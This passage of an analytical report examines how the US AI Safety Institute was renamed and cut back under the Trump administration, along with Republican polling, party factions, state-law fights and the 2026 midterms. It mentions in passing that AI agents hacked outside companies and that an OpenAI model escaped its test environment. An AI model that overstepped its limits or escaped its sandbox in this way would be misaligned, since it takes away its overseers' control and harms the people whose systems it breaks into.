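The center's independence is still a serious concern. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reported that critics feared the White House would politicize decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften findings to please technology companies. Others thought the center might gain influence and money. Transformer counted only about $15 million in funding for the center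 for 2026, including part of a loan from a government technology fund.

No statute protects the center, so it never had much legal independence. But a political official can now more easily see an unfavorable result early and ask for a different one, or for none. In 2024 Cruz attacked the institute as "run by White House political officials", which described Kelly's background more than the institute's place in government. By 2026, under a president from Cruz's party, the description was closer to the truth.

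### Why the center got another new name

The center's 2026 name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came from a government-wide change in terminology. On September 29, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that replaced the official term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to write a legal definition.

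Trump said he renamed AI because "artificial" did not describe the technology. "It's superior intelligence," he told a meeting of technology executives, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico describing the order as an attempt to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". Both explanations can be true, and neither has much to do with the center. Terrill reported that some experts thought the new term more aspirational than accurate.

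The Pentagon also adopted the term "super intelligence", and the State Department told its staff to use it in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift now describes that uplift as "SI-driven".

The 2026 renaming is therefore poor evidence of hostility to AI safety. The word "safety" had already been removed in 2025, when Lutnick gave censorship as a reason for the change. The order does not fully explain the new name, since replacing "AI" with "SI" would have been enough. Whoever chose the name also put "innovation" before "standards" and kept initials that look almost the same as the old ones.

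Trump adopted the new term, "superintelligence," from the people his allies called doomers. Researchers worried about catastrophic risk had used it for years to mean AI far more capable than people, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it famous with a 2014 book about the danger of losing control of such systems. The term did not become partisan in the way that "safety" had.

### The memo on effective altruism

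In the week before Trump signed that order, a memo about effective altruism (EA) was circulating in the White House. Axios obtained the memo and reported that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it. The memo described EA as a fringe, cult-like movement that "built the AI-doom pipeline", and named Amodei among the people who built its network.

The memo began with the ideas most likely to put off conservatives, claiming that EA put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It also brought up abortion, veganism, civil rights for "digital minds" and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. It connected Amodei to the movement through people, without directly connecting him to those ideas. Its section on "the Anthropic knot" included his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and her husband, who once led a foundation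 that funded AI safety work.

Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy, so his connection to effective altruism (EA) is clear. EA's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Calling Amodei a founder of EA is less convincing, because the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill did much more to start it, and Amodei spent those years as a scientist and AI researcher.

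Anthropic's leaders have denied belonging to the effective altruism (EA) movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write Claude's guiding principles, said that EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member. These denials concern whether the company's leaders are effective altruists today and don't address the claim that people and money from EA helped create the company. Anthropic also had a reason to play down the connection, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

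Even an accurate history of those ties would not show whether Amodei's warnings are right, since a funder with eccentric views about shrimp can still be correct about computer security. The memo also leaves out recent events when it explains where the fear comes from. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run competing AI developers, also called for slower development that month, after AI agents had hacked outside companies.

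EA donors paid for much of the early research on catastrophic risk. A fairer version of the memo's complaint would be that the conclusions of this research therefore deserve outside review, as House members of both parties argued in 2023. EA also has critics outside Trump's circle, including a Democratic donor with money in an AI company who told Axios that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". But the memo seems to have been intended more to create a target for the midterm campaign than to improve research. Sources told Axios that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety.

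The memo is good evidence of how some of Trump's allies wanted him to see AI safety in September 2026. It carries less weight than an order or a dismissal, because its author held no White House job and no known decision about the center resulted from it. Axios described the memo as being about a movement and a company, and its account did not mention the center.

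## Where Republicans and voters depart from the coding

The partisan coding of AI safety was strong among some party leaders, investors and activists but much weaker among ordinary voters. Trump's surrogates reportedly saw Dario Amodei's focus on safety as a weakness to exploit in the midterm campaign, but in 2026 majorities of Republican voters told pollsters that they wanted the government to test advanced AI models or regulate the companies that build them. Republican governors and state legislators also fought attempts in Washington to block state AI laws. By autumn, though, Democrats had an advantage on the issue and were writing most of the toughest bills, so it may be becoming partisan in a different way.

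### What Republican voters wanted

Most Republicans (79%) and Democrats (85%) favored a new federal agency for AI, according to *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, a survey released on July 16, 2026, by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. The agency would monitor new AI programs, define best practices and enforce regulations, so it would have far more power than the AI Safety Institute ever had. The national figures came from 2,509 adults surveyed in February. The program also surveyed 19,564 people in competitive states and House districts, where Republican support ranged from 66% to 85%.

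Mentioning bias did not seem to deter Republicans from supporting AI testing. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 78% of them favored requiring new AI programs to pass a government-designed test before making decisions about things like loans and hiring. One purpose given in the question was preventing "unintended biases." The question did not mention race or equity, and doing so might have changed some answers.

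These numbers probably overstate the agreement. The pollsters chose proposals that had won support from both parties in earlier surveys, and the AI questions included no opposing arguments. The release names the program's partners but not its funders. In 2025 the University of Maryland used a more demanding method, giving 1,202 adults a briefing and the best arguments on each side before asking for their views. Even then, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

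The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found lower but still substantial Republican support for more regulation. In its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults that the center commissioned, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, the figure was 58%, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though a change that small could be chance. Only 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much.

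The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors stricter rules, asked more directly about testing in *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters. One question had them choose between a focus on "AI opportunity" and a focus on "AI safety review", almost the same contrast that JD Vance drew in Paris. Republicans preferred safety review by 62% to 23%. They may have been responding to the description, which mentioned cyberattacks and bioweapons, rather than to the word "safety". But *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters with no sponsor named in its results, offered only the words "safety" and "innovation", and 73% of Republicans chose safety.

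Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had lobbied for the institute, surveyed 750 Republican voters in May. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked them to choose between quotations from two Trump officials. David Sacks's "We've got to let the private sector cook" got 12%, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's "We're going to make sure that things stay safe" got 71%. The Sacks quotation was not his best argument. On another question, 91% chose some kind of government review, which is unsurprising because the options were two kinds of review and "neither".

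| Poll, 2026 | Who ran it | Position | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, February | University program | Create a federal AI agency | 79% | 85% |
| ARI, May | Advocacy group | Require independent testing by law | 71% | Not surveyed |
| AIPI, June | Advocacy group | Support government safety testing | 65% | 56% |
| AIPI, June | Advocacy group | Require review before release | 62% | 70% |
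| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | University center | Government has done too little | 58% | 80% |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Not named | Put safety before innovation | 73% | 80% |

In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42% between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Among his other voters, 54% put safety first. Only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI.

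The campaign against "woke AI" was less popular than any of these safety measures. In August 2025, YouGov's *Policy Support* asked whether the government should refuse contracts to AI companies whose models promote DEI or anything else it regards as ideological bias. Among adults of all parties, 29% supported this and 46% opposed it.

### How wording and party cues change the answers

Republican support for international rules depended heavily on how pollsters asked. The Program for Public Consultation asked simply whether people favored a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, and 78% of Republicans did. When AIPI gave arguments for and against shared safety standards, 49% of Republicans supported them and 33% were opposed. When a Fox News (2026) poll made 1,002 registered voters choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, about six in ten Republicans preferred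 the latter.

The party in power seems to matter too. In AIPI's poll, Republicans were nine points more supportive of government safety testing than Democrats, perhaps because Trump's administration would be doing the testing. The party samples were small, so some of the gap could be chance. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that in surveys from 2022 and 2023, when Biden was president, Republican local officials were significantly less supportive than Democrats of regulation to make AI "safe, robust, and fair". The first of those surveys predated the institute, so some of that difference probably reflects a general Republican distrust of regulation.

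An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could describe the same testing office to everyone but call it an "AI Safety Institute" for a randomly chosen half and a "Center for AI Standards" for the rest. Any difference in support would be due to the name. They could also vary whether the description credits Biden or Trump. No published experiment of this kind is known.

The closest test came from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports its survey of almost 6,200 Americans, with large samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. The group showed people statements about AI from Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley and Marc Andreessen. It removed the speakers' names and varied the order to keep reputations from affecting the answers, as it explains in *The Artificial Politics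 of Artificial Intelligence*. Voters agreed more with the pope, who wanted AI designed for human good, and with Hawley, who called it a threat, than with Andreessen, who was optimistic. The result depends on which quotations the group picked, and it doesn't show how people would answer if they knew who was speaking.

A randomized experiment on endorsements suggests that Trump could move many Republicans toward AI safety rules or away from them, although the experiment was not about AI. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* reports that the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 more a month in taxes for a bill he endorsed. His endorsement had a larger effect than those of Republican lawmakers.

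Other researchers are studying why AI has divided voters so little. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in an experiment on this question. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment that ran until November 2026, researchers randomly assigned participants to think about different parts of their identity, such as their economic position. Participants then divided $100 among four organizations that deal with different effects of AI. The results are not yet public.

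Campaigners have looked for wording that appeals to both conservatives and liberals. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people registered their reactions to messages as they heard them. An argument for guardrails appealed to both sides when it began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment before raising future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would agree.

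### The Republican factions

Republican politicians disagree about AI more than the attacks on the institute suggest. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) distinguishes a "Tech Right" from "MAGA Populists", and two other groups are important in Congress.

| Faction | Examples | What they accept | How they describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology investors** | Sacks, Andreessen | Voluntary restraint by companies; one federal law in place of state laws | Innovation |
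| **Populists** | Hawley, Steve Bannon | Limits on AI companies over jobs, children and existential risk | "Pro-human" AI, opposition to Big Tech |
| **Child-safety advocates** | Marsha Blackburn | Protections for children and for artists' voices and likenesses | Protecting kids and creators |
| **National security conservatives** | Ted Budd, Jay Obernolte | Government testing for cyberattacks and weapons; close study of Chinese models | Security |

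The populists accept the AI safety concerns that Ted Cruz had dismissed as "all theoretical". *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". Bannon, a former Trump strategist, had joined forces with Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist. Sacks, by contrast, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought AI was moving too fast, they could slow down without using Washington to slow their competitors.

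Blackburn sponsored the 2024 bill to establish the institute. Her later proposal is called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, and its full title spells out the president's name and includes the phrase "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", which the bill is meant to eliminate, according to the Institute for Family Studies. Supporters of AI rules can avoid the partisan associations of "AI safety" by giving the rules a Republican name.

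Some critics of the populists also support the government's testing center. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* warns against an alliance of the populist left and right that might pause AI development or block data centers. The organization prefers a coalition of pro-innovation centrists from both parties, and lists support for the testing center among the policies that coalition could pursue.

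### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

Republican senators had to choose between these factions in the summer of 2025. The House had passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Cruz championed a version that would have withheld federal money for broadband or AI infrastructure from states that regulated AI. He and other supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China.

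*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes how the plan collapsed. Cruz offered Blackburn a compromise that would last five years and exempt some laws protecting children and musicians. She backed out, saying there were problems with the language, and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. "But you know who has passed it? It is our states," Blackburn said of laws on children's safety and deepfakes. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

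Cruz blamed China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader, "transgender groups" and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted "to use blue state regulations to mandate woke AI". He did not mention his Republican opponents. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, had led most Republican governors in signing a letter against the ban. She called the result "a monumental win for Republican Governors".

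The vote count exaggerates how united senators were. Cruz voted to remove the provision once he knew he had lost, and he claimed the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Many Republicans also wanted to protect states' rights and may have had no strong views on AI. The governors' letter is better evidence, because the governors opposed their party's leaders while the outcome was still uncertain. Cruz's warning about "woke AI" did not persuade them that state AI laws were a left-wing project.

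Voters mostly agreed with the governors. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media commissioned a poll on the ban that spring, and its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports opposition across the political spectrum. But in 2026, 59% of Trump voters told POLITICO that the federal government should set AI rules, while 24% preferred the states. They seem to have cared more about having rules than about which government wrote them.

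The White House kept trying to limit state AI laws. After a second attempt in Congress failed, Trump ordered his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. In Utah and Florida, the conflict over AI safety was between Republicans. Trump's administration opposed a Utah AI safety bill, whose Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, complained of "an unelected federal bureaucrat". Florida Governor Ron DeSantis pushed an AI "bill of rights", but it failed too.

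### Trump's voluntary pact with AI companies

By summer 2026 the Trump administration was itself considering more oversight. Bloomberg reported on July 17 that officials might create an independent regulator to vet the safety of AI models, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Trump sounded less worried. Basu reported that on September 13 he attributed new safety warnings to "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen", although the heads of several leading AI companies were among those calling for a slower pace.

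On September 29 Trump announced an agreement with those companies, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Executives at the meeting included Elon Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The companies promised internal controls to make sure their models behave as intended. They also agreed to have outside auditors check those controls and confirm that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

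TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that the pact set no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Companies could apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. Trump also promised a board to oversee AI safety but did not say who would sit on it.

The pact shows that Trump could endorse much of what AI safety advocates wanted, including outside checks on dangerous behavior, as long as it was voluntary. This left him at odds with many of his voters, since 82% of the Republicans in ARI's poll had agreed that Big Tech companies building powerful AI should not "police themselves". In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults released a day after the announcement, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

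But Trump was under little pressure from his own party to go further. Two weeks before the pact, 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure, according to *Trump and AI*.

### Money and results in the midterms

AI-focused political groups had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by November 6, Gage calculated from campaign finance data. Groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted safety rules or opposed the industry spent $44.4 million. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the main network for light regulation, and Brockman and his wife together gave another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which is on the other side.

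Public First Action tried to keep AI safety bipartisan. It had ties to separate campaign groups for Republicans and Democrats, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, and sent candidates a questionnaire on subjects such as transparency, children and national security. Its Democratic candidates won, including Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. Most of its Republican candidates lost, although Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

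The national swing against Republicans explains the defeats of those who supported AI safety better than their views on AI do. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Republicans backed by pro-AI groups lost too. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Senate in Michigan, said in September that "we must slow down development". A pro-AI group still spent about $1 million supporting him, and he lost.

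Voters were clearer about data centers, the large computing sites that many people blame for higher electricity bills, and went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't measure how many voters were thinking about catastrophic risk. Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

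### Is safety becoming a Democratic issue?

The election still left Congress with fewer Republicans who had campaigned with support from safety groups. Voters were also coming to associate the issue with Democrats. In Navigator Research's earlier poll, *Views of AI and data centers*, 25% trusted Republicans more on AI, 23% trusted Democrats more, and most trusted neither or did not know. By September 2026 Democrats had a "significant advantage", according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a self-funded survey of 1,074 likely voters.

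Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024, but The Washington Times (2026), citing the Axios Harris poll, reported that Republicans had since warmed to them and Democrats had turned against them. If that continues, Republicans may come to see safety rules as an attack on companies they like.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, majorities of both parties wanted more AI regulation but disagreed over who should carry it out. Among Democrats, 73% said Kamala Harris would have handled it better than Trump, compared with 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues in the survey.

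In Congress, the parties disagree mostly about whether the government should be able to compel AI companies to act. Republicans on the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to make the voluntary testing center permanent. Far fewer have supported giving the government power to stop a model's release. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, identifies disagreement over policy tools as one thing that can turn a new issue partisan.

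By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer. Two came from Democrats, Representative Lori Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, had one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions.

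Republicans in Congress have given weak support to ideas that most Republican voters say they like. But senators can oppose a licensing system because they distrust regulators, without thinking that safety is a cover for censorship. Some Republican leaders have accepted narrower requirements. In September John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but to pass a law they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

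## How much of the institute's treatment the coding explains

A new president might have made many of the 2025 changes to the AI Safety Institute even if nobody had accused it of censorship. The partisan coding of "AI safety" is the best explanation for the changes in wording, but it explains the job cuts poorly. If it were the only cause, one would expect the institute to have been closed.

### Five rival explanations

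The institute's treatment may have causes other than partisan coding. Trump may simply have been undoing whatever Biden had started. Government-wide staff cuts may have hit the institute without targeting it. AI companies and investors may have pressed for less regulation. Rivalry with China may have given officials a new use for the institute. Governments in general may also have been turning from "safety" to "security", a word that fits threats such as hacking and weapons better than problems such as biased hiring software.

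An observer in January 2025 would have expected different things depending on which explanation was right:

| | Name | Mandate | Staff | Partners | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partisan coding** | "Safety" goes | Bias and misinformation go, and testing is suspect | People with ties to Biden, EA or Anthropic go | Terms adopt the critics' vocabulary | Doubtful |
| **Undoing Biden** | Any new name | Biden's priorities go, whatever the subject | Biden's appointees go | Biden's terms go | Closed, or relaunched as Trump's |
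| **General staff cuts** | No change | No change on paper | The newest employees go | No change | Doubtful, because most staff are new |
| **Industry pressure** | A word like "innovation" | Tests stay voluntary | Testers stay | Companies gain influence | Kept if companies find it useful |
| **Rivalry with China** | No clear expectation | Foreign models join the list | Testers stay | Closer ties to intelligence agencies | Kept and strengthened |
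| **Turn to security** | "Security" | Attacks and weapons stay, bias goes | Testers stay | Closer ties to defense agencies | Kept |

Trump's officials kept some of Biden's AI policies. FedScoop pointed out in June 2025 that several activities had carried over, including the use of federal land for data centers. Dean Ball, a conservative policy analyst, worked in the White House science office for four months that year and led the drafting of the AI Action Plan. In *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the administration was strengthening Biden's framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, a safeguard against people who want to build a virus. But he also defended the administration's decision to drop Biden's rule on where American companies could sell AI chips.

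Ball thought some overlap was unavoidable in a young field and compared it to both parties using the concept of interest rates in financial regulation. Officials seem to have kept the Biden policies they found useful. So the institute's origin under Biden was a handicap, but it did not determine what happened to the institute.

Pressure from companies could even have helped the institute. Reich (2025) argued in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that voluntary testing serves companies' interests. He gave the talk two months after leaving the institute's leadership team. He argued that companies can tell the public they are "not grading our own homework", and that outside tests may help protect them from liability.

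Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, noted that OpenAI asked the White House that same month to reimagine the institute as a single, efficient "front door" to the government. In June, Commerce made the renamed center "industry's primary point of contact". The similarity suggests that OpenAI's request may have influenced the change, but doesn't prove it. Carvão and colleagues group OpenAI with the investors at Andreessen Horowitz as opponents of heavy regulation, but OpenAI had signed the 2024 letter asking Congress to make the institute permanent, and Andreessen Horowitz had not.

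### Scoring the main actions

In the table below, "yes" means an explanation would have led an observer to expect the action, "no" means it would have led them to expect the opposite, and a dash means it has little bearing on the action. The scores are judgments, and a reader could reasonably move several by one step.

| Action | Coding | Undoing Biden | General cuts | Industry pressure | China | Security |
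|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Revoking Biden's AI order, January 2025** | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | – |
| **Keeping institute staff from the Paris summit, February** | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| **Firing probationary staff at NIST, March** | – | Partly | Yes | – | – | – |
| **Rewriting the partners' agreement, March** | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | Partly |
| **Dropping "safety" from the name, June** | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | – | Partly |
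| **Omitting AI-generated content from the duties, June** | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | Yes |
| **Keeping tests for cyberattacks and weapons, June** | No | No | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Adding work on foreign models, June** | – | – | – | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **Removing Collin Burns, April 2026** | Partly | – | – | – | – | – |

The partisan coding explains several cases well, but another explanation usually works just as well. For example, any one of three reasons would have been enough for Trump to revoke Biden's AI order. The Republican platform had called its ideas left-wing, Trump was also revoking dozens of orders on other subjects, and Ball said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the order had been "unpopular in Silicon Valley".

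The partners' agreement is the strongest evidence that the partisan coding affected the institute's treatment. Besides deleting "AI safety" and "AI fairness," officials asked partners to work on "ideological bias," which was the critics' own complaint. The deletions alone would have removed Biden's priorities, and officials who wanted to emphasize security would have written about attacks and weapons.

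The new name is harder to explain, partly because officials nearly chose one that kept the word "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that plan, citing two sources, five days before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name. An early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before.

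The draft name would have been enough to mark the office as Trump's. The announcement also claimed it for him, opening with "Under the direction of President Trump", as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page shows, much as the 2023 headline had begun with Biden. So a wish to replace Biden's label does not explain why someone then took "safety" out. It is not publicly known who did that or why. Perhaps several names were circulating and Axios's sources had seen only one. But Lutnick cited censorship when explaining the change, which fits the coding better than anything else in the table.

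The late change also shows that not everyone in the administration was averse to the word "safety", since in late May at least some officials were willing to use it in the name of a federal office.

The row on cyberattack and weapons tests is the strongest evidence against the coding as an explanation. If officials had believed that testing was a cover for censorship, we would expect them to have ended it or at least moved it elsewhere. They kept it in the same agency, on the same voluntary terms. The coding may partly explain their focus on "demonstrable" risks, but a security official with no view of effective altruism could have chosen the same focus.

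Some of these explanations also overlap. Whitford (2025), in *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role*, wrote that Republicans equated "safety" with burdensome regulation and stifled innovation. A company that lobbied against regulation and a senator who disliked the word could therefore want the same change for related reasons, which makes it impossible to say what percentage of the institute's treatment the coding explains.

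### Burns and the quarrel with Anthropic

None of the five rival explanations fits Burns's removal as the center's director. The most likely cause was the administration's fight with Anthropic, his former employer, so how much the partisan coding explains his removal depends on how much of that fight was about AI safety.

Some of the White House's annoyance with Anthropic was plainly about other policies. In June 2025, four months before David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted reports that the White House was annoyed with the company for lobbying against its policies, including the proposed ban on state AI laws and an AI deal with the United Arab Emirates. A company that had never mentioned catastrophic risk could have caused the same annoyance by opposing both.

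Ball described another ordinary reason to reject someone like Burns. He told Statecraft that the White House personnel office, like every administration's, screens candidates for loyalty to the president. Trump's staff also wanted to know whether a candidate could predict the president's position on an issue. If the White House applied a similar standard to Burns, his recent job at a company in a legal fight with the government would have counted against him whatever he thought about AI risk.

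The coding still gets a "partly", because Sacks and others had described Anthropic in the same terms that Republicans used for Biden's AI program.

### CISA, Britain and the rest of NIST

CISA's misinformation team and the AI institute faced similar accusations, but the administration ended CISA's remaining misinformation work within weeks and continued the institute's tests. Legal protection can't explain the difference, because no statute mentioned either program.

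The two offices' work better explains their different treatment. CISA had passed Americans' posts to social media platforms, whereas the institute had tested whether models could hack computers. AI companies also wanted the institute to continue, while even associations of state election officials had wanted CISA to stop. Trump's officials seem to have disregarded the shared label when they decided which work to end.

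Britain also renamed its institute, but without a similar partisan fight. The Labour government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Reich said that, as far as he could tell, the change was only branding. Labour had inherited the institute from a Conservative government, so in Britain, as in the US, a new governing party renamed its predecessor's office.

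But Britain may not be a fully separate case. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, noted that the change followed Vice President JD Vance's critical remarks at the summit. Improve the News' *UK* summarizes two competing readings. One is that "security" better described what the institute had always done, and the other is that Britain was trying to appease the United States. If the second reading is right, the American coding helped cause the British renaming too. A government would not normally plan such a change in the three days after Vance's remarks, but British officials had known since November that they would be dealing with Trump.

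The replacement name is more revealing, because "Security" fairly describes most of what both institutes tested and Commerce could have used it. Commerce instead chose "Standards and Innovation", which barely suggests danger of any kind. A general turn toward security therefore explains the American center's duties better than it explains the name.

The clearest evidence about the staff cuts comes from the rest of NIST. More than half of the people NIST fired in March 2025 worked in the CHIPS offices, which had no connection to "safety". The institute fared better than those offices, the opposite of what one would expect if the coding explained the cuts. Two weeks before the firings, Axios (2025) reported that it was unclear whether officials were targeting the institute for its work or because its new employees were the easiest to fire.

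Biden had signed the CHIPS Act, so the comparison doesn't rule out a wish to undo his programs. But disruption at Commerce also reached agencies not associated with him. Ball's interviewer at Statecraft cited a report that Lutnick was personally approving every contract worth more than $100,000, and that more than 200 contracts, some for bulk orders of office supplies, were awaiting approval at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which forecasts the weather.

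### What officials said about motive

The most useful testimony comes from Ball, who wrote about the institute before he joined the administration. In his March 2025 Hyperdimensional essay, *On the US AI Safety Institute*, he traced the threat of firings to a memo that the government's personnel office sent on Trump's first day. The memo suggested that agencies consider dismissing probationary employees, who included virtually everyone at the institute. Ball called this "an existential threat" but described it as an unintended result of cost-cutting. The personnel office later clarified that it was not ordering agencies to fire anyone.

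In the same essay, Ball wrote that many people in Washington believed the institute was helping to make AI "woke" or to censor it. He thought they were mistaken, and knew of no institute publication that he would call woke. He thought NIST as a whole was more concerned with bias and misinformation than the institute was, and that the Biden administration had "polluted the notion of AI safety" by stretching it to cover those subjects as well as catastrophic risks. He wanted the government to keep the institute and increase its budget.

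Ball is a good witness on this point because he accepted much of the conservative case. In his Cognitive Revolution interview that August, he said Biden's officials had been "totally committed" to using regulation to politicize chatbots' answers. The public evidence does not support a claim that strong, but someone who believed it had no reason to judge Biden's institute leniently. He has since joined OpenAI to lead a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Because the center tests OpenAI's models, his later views on it carry a possible conflict of interest.

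Ball also said that a year earlier, many on the right would have dismissed worries about alignment and loss of control as "lefty doomer stuff" and "EA stuff". He said they then began asking how anyone could know what values a chatbot held, and found that AI safety researchers had been working on the same question. He had been telling conservatives to stop "fighting the last battle" over social media. If he was right that opinion was changing, that helps explain why the administration kept the testing while its public language was still hostile.

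That language may have had a separate audience. *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a discussion on another podcast, covered Trump's "woke AI" order, which opened with a strong attack on diversity programs but then set much milder rules. Alan Rozenshtein, one of the hosts, said the order seemed to have two authors. Ball partly agreed, though he said the internal discussions had been nuanced throughout. Lutnick's announcement of the new center has the same split, with a complaint about censorship followed by a list of fairly ordinary technical duties.

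Reich said in March 2025 that he saw no deliberate decision to cut the office. Most of the people hired under Biden were still there, he said, and no company had withdrawn from voluntary testing. He had left the institute by choice just before the inauguration, partly because he was uncertain about its future and partly because he wanted time for other projects before returning to teach. But he worried that a "blunt force" approach to probationary employees might unintentionally wreck the institute.

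Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, didn't complain either. Fortune reported that she wrote in her farewell post that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill. But departing officials are usually polite, so her post is weak evidence about why she left or what she expected.

A former senior Commerce employee who had worked closely with the institute blamed the word "safety" most directly. This person told Axios that being "allergic" to "safety" would leave the government with less insight into powerful models and Lutnick with less influence. The remark was anonymous, and it concerned cuts that turned out much smaller than people feared.

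None of these witnesses is known to have chosen the new name. Lutnick may have been repeating a popular line about censorship without much thought, but his words are still the most direct evidence of motive.

### Did the new name protect the work?

Supporters of AI safety had been changing their vocabulary to win over officials long before 2025. Reich recalled that people in the field first spoke of "existential risk" and later of "catastrophic risk". They then demonstrated to national security officials how AI might help someone make a biological weapon, which got the officials' attention when talk of human extinction had not. He thought the institute's relatively narrow focus on national security was helping it under Trump.

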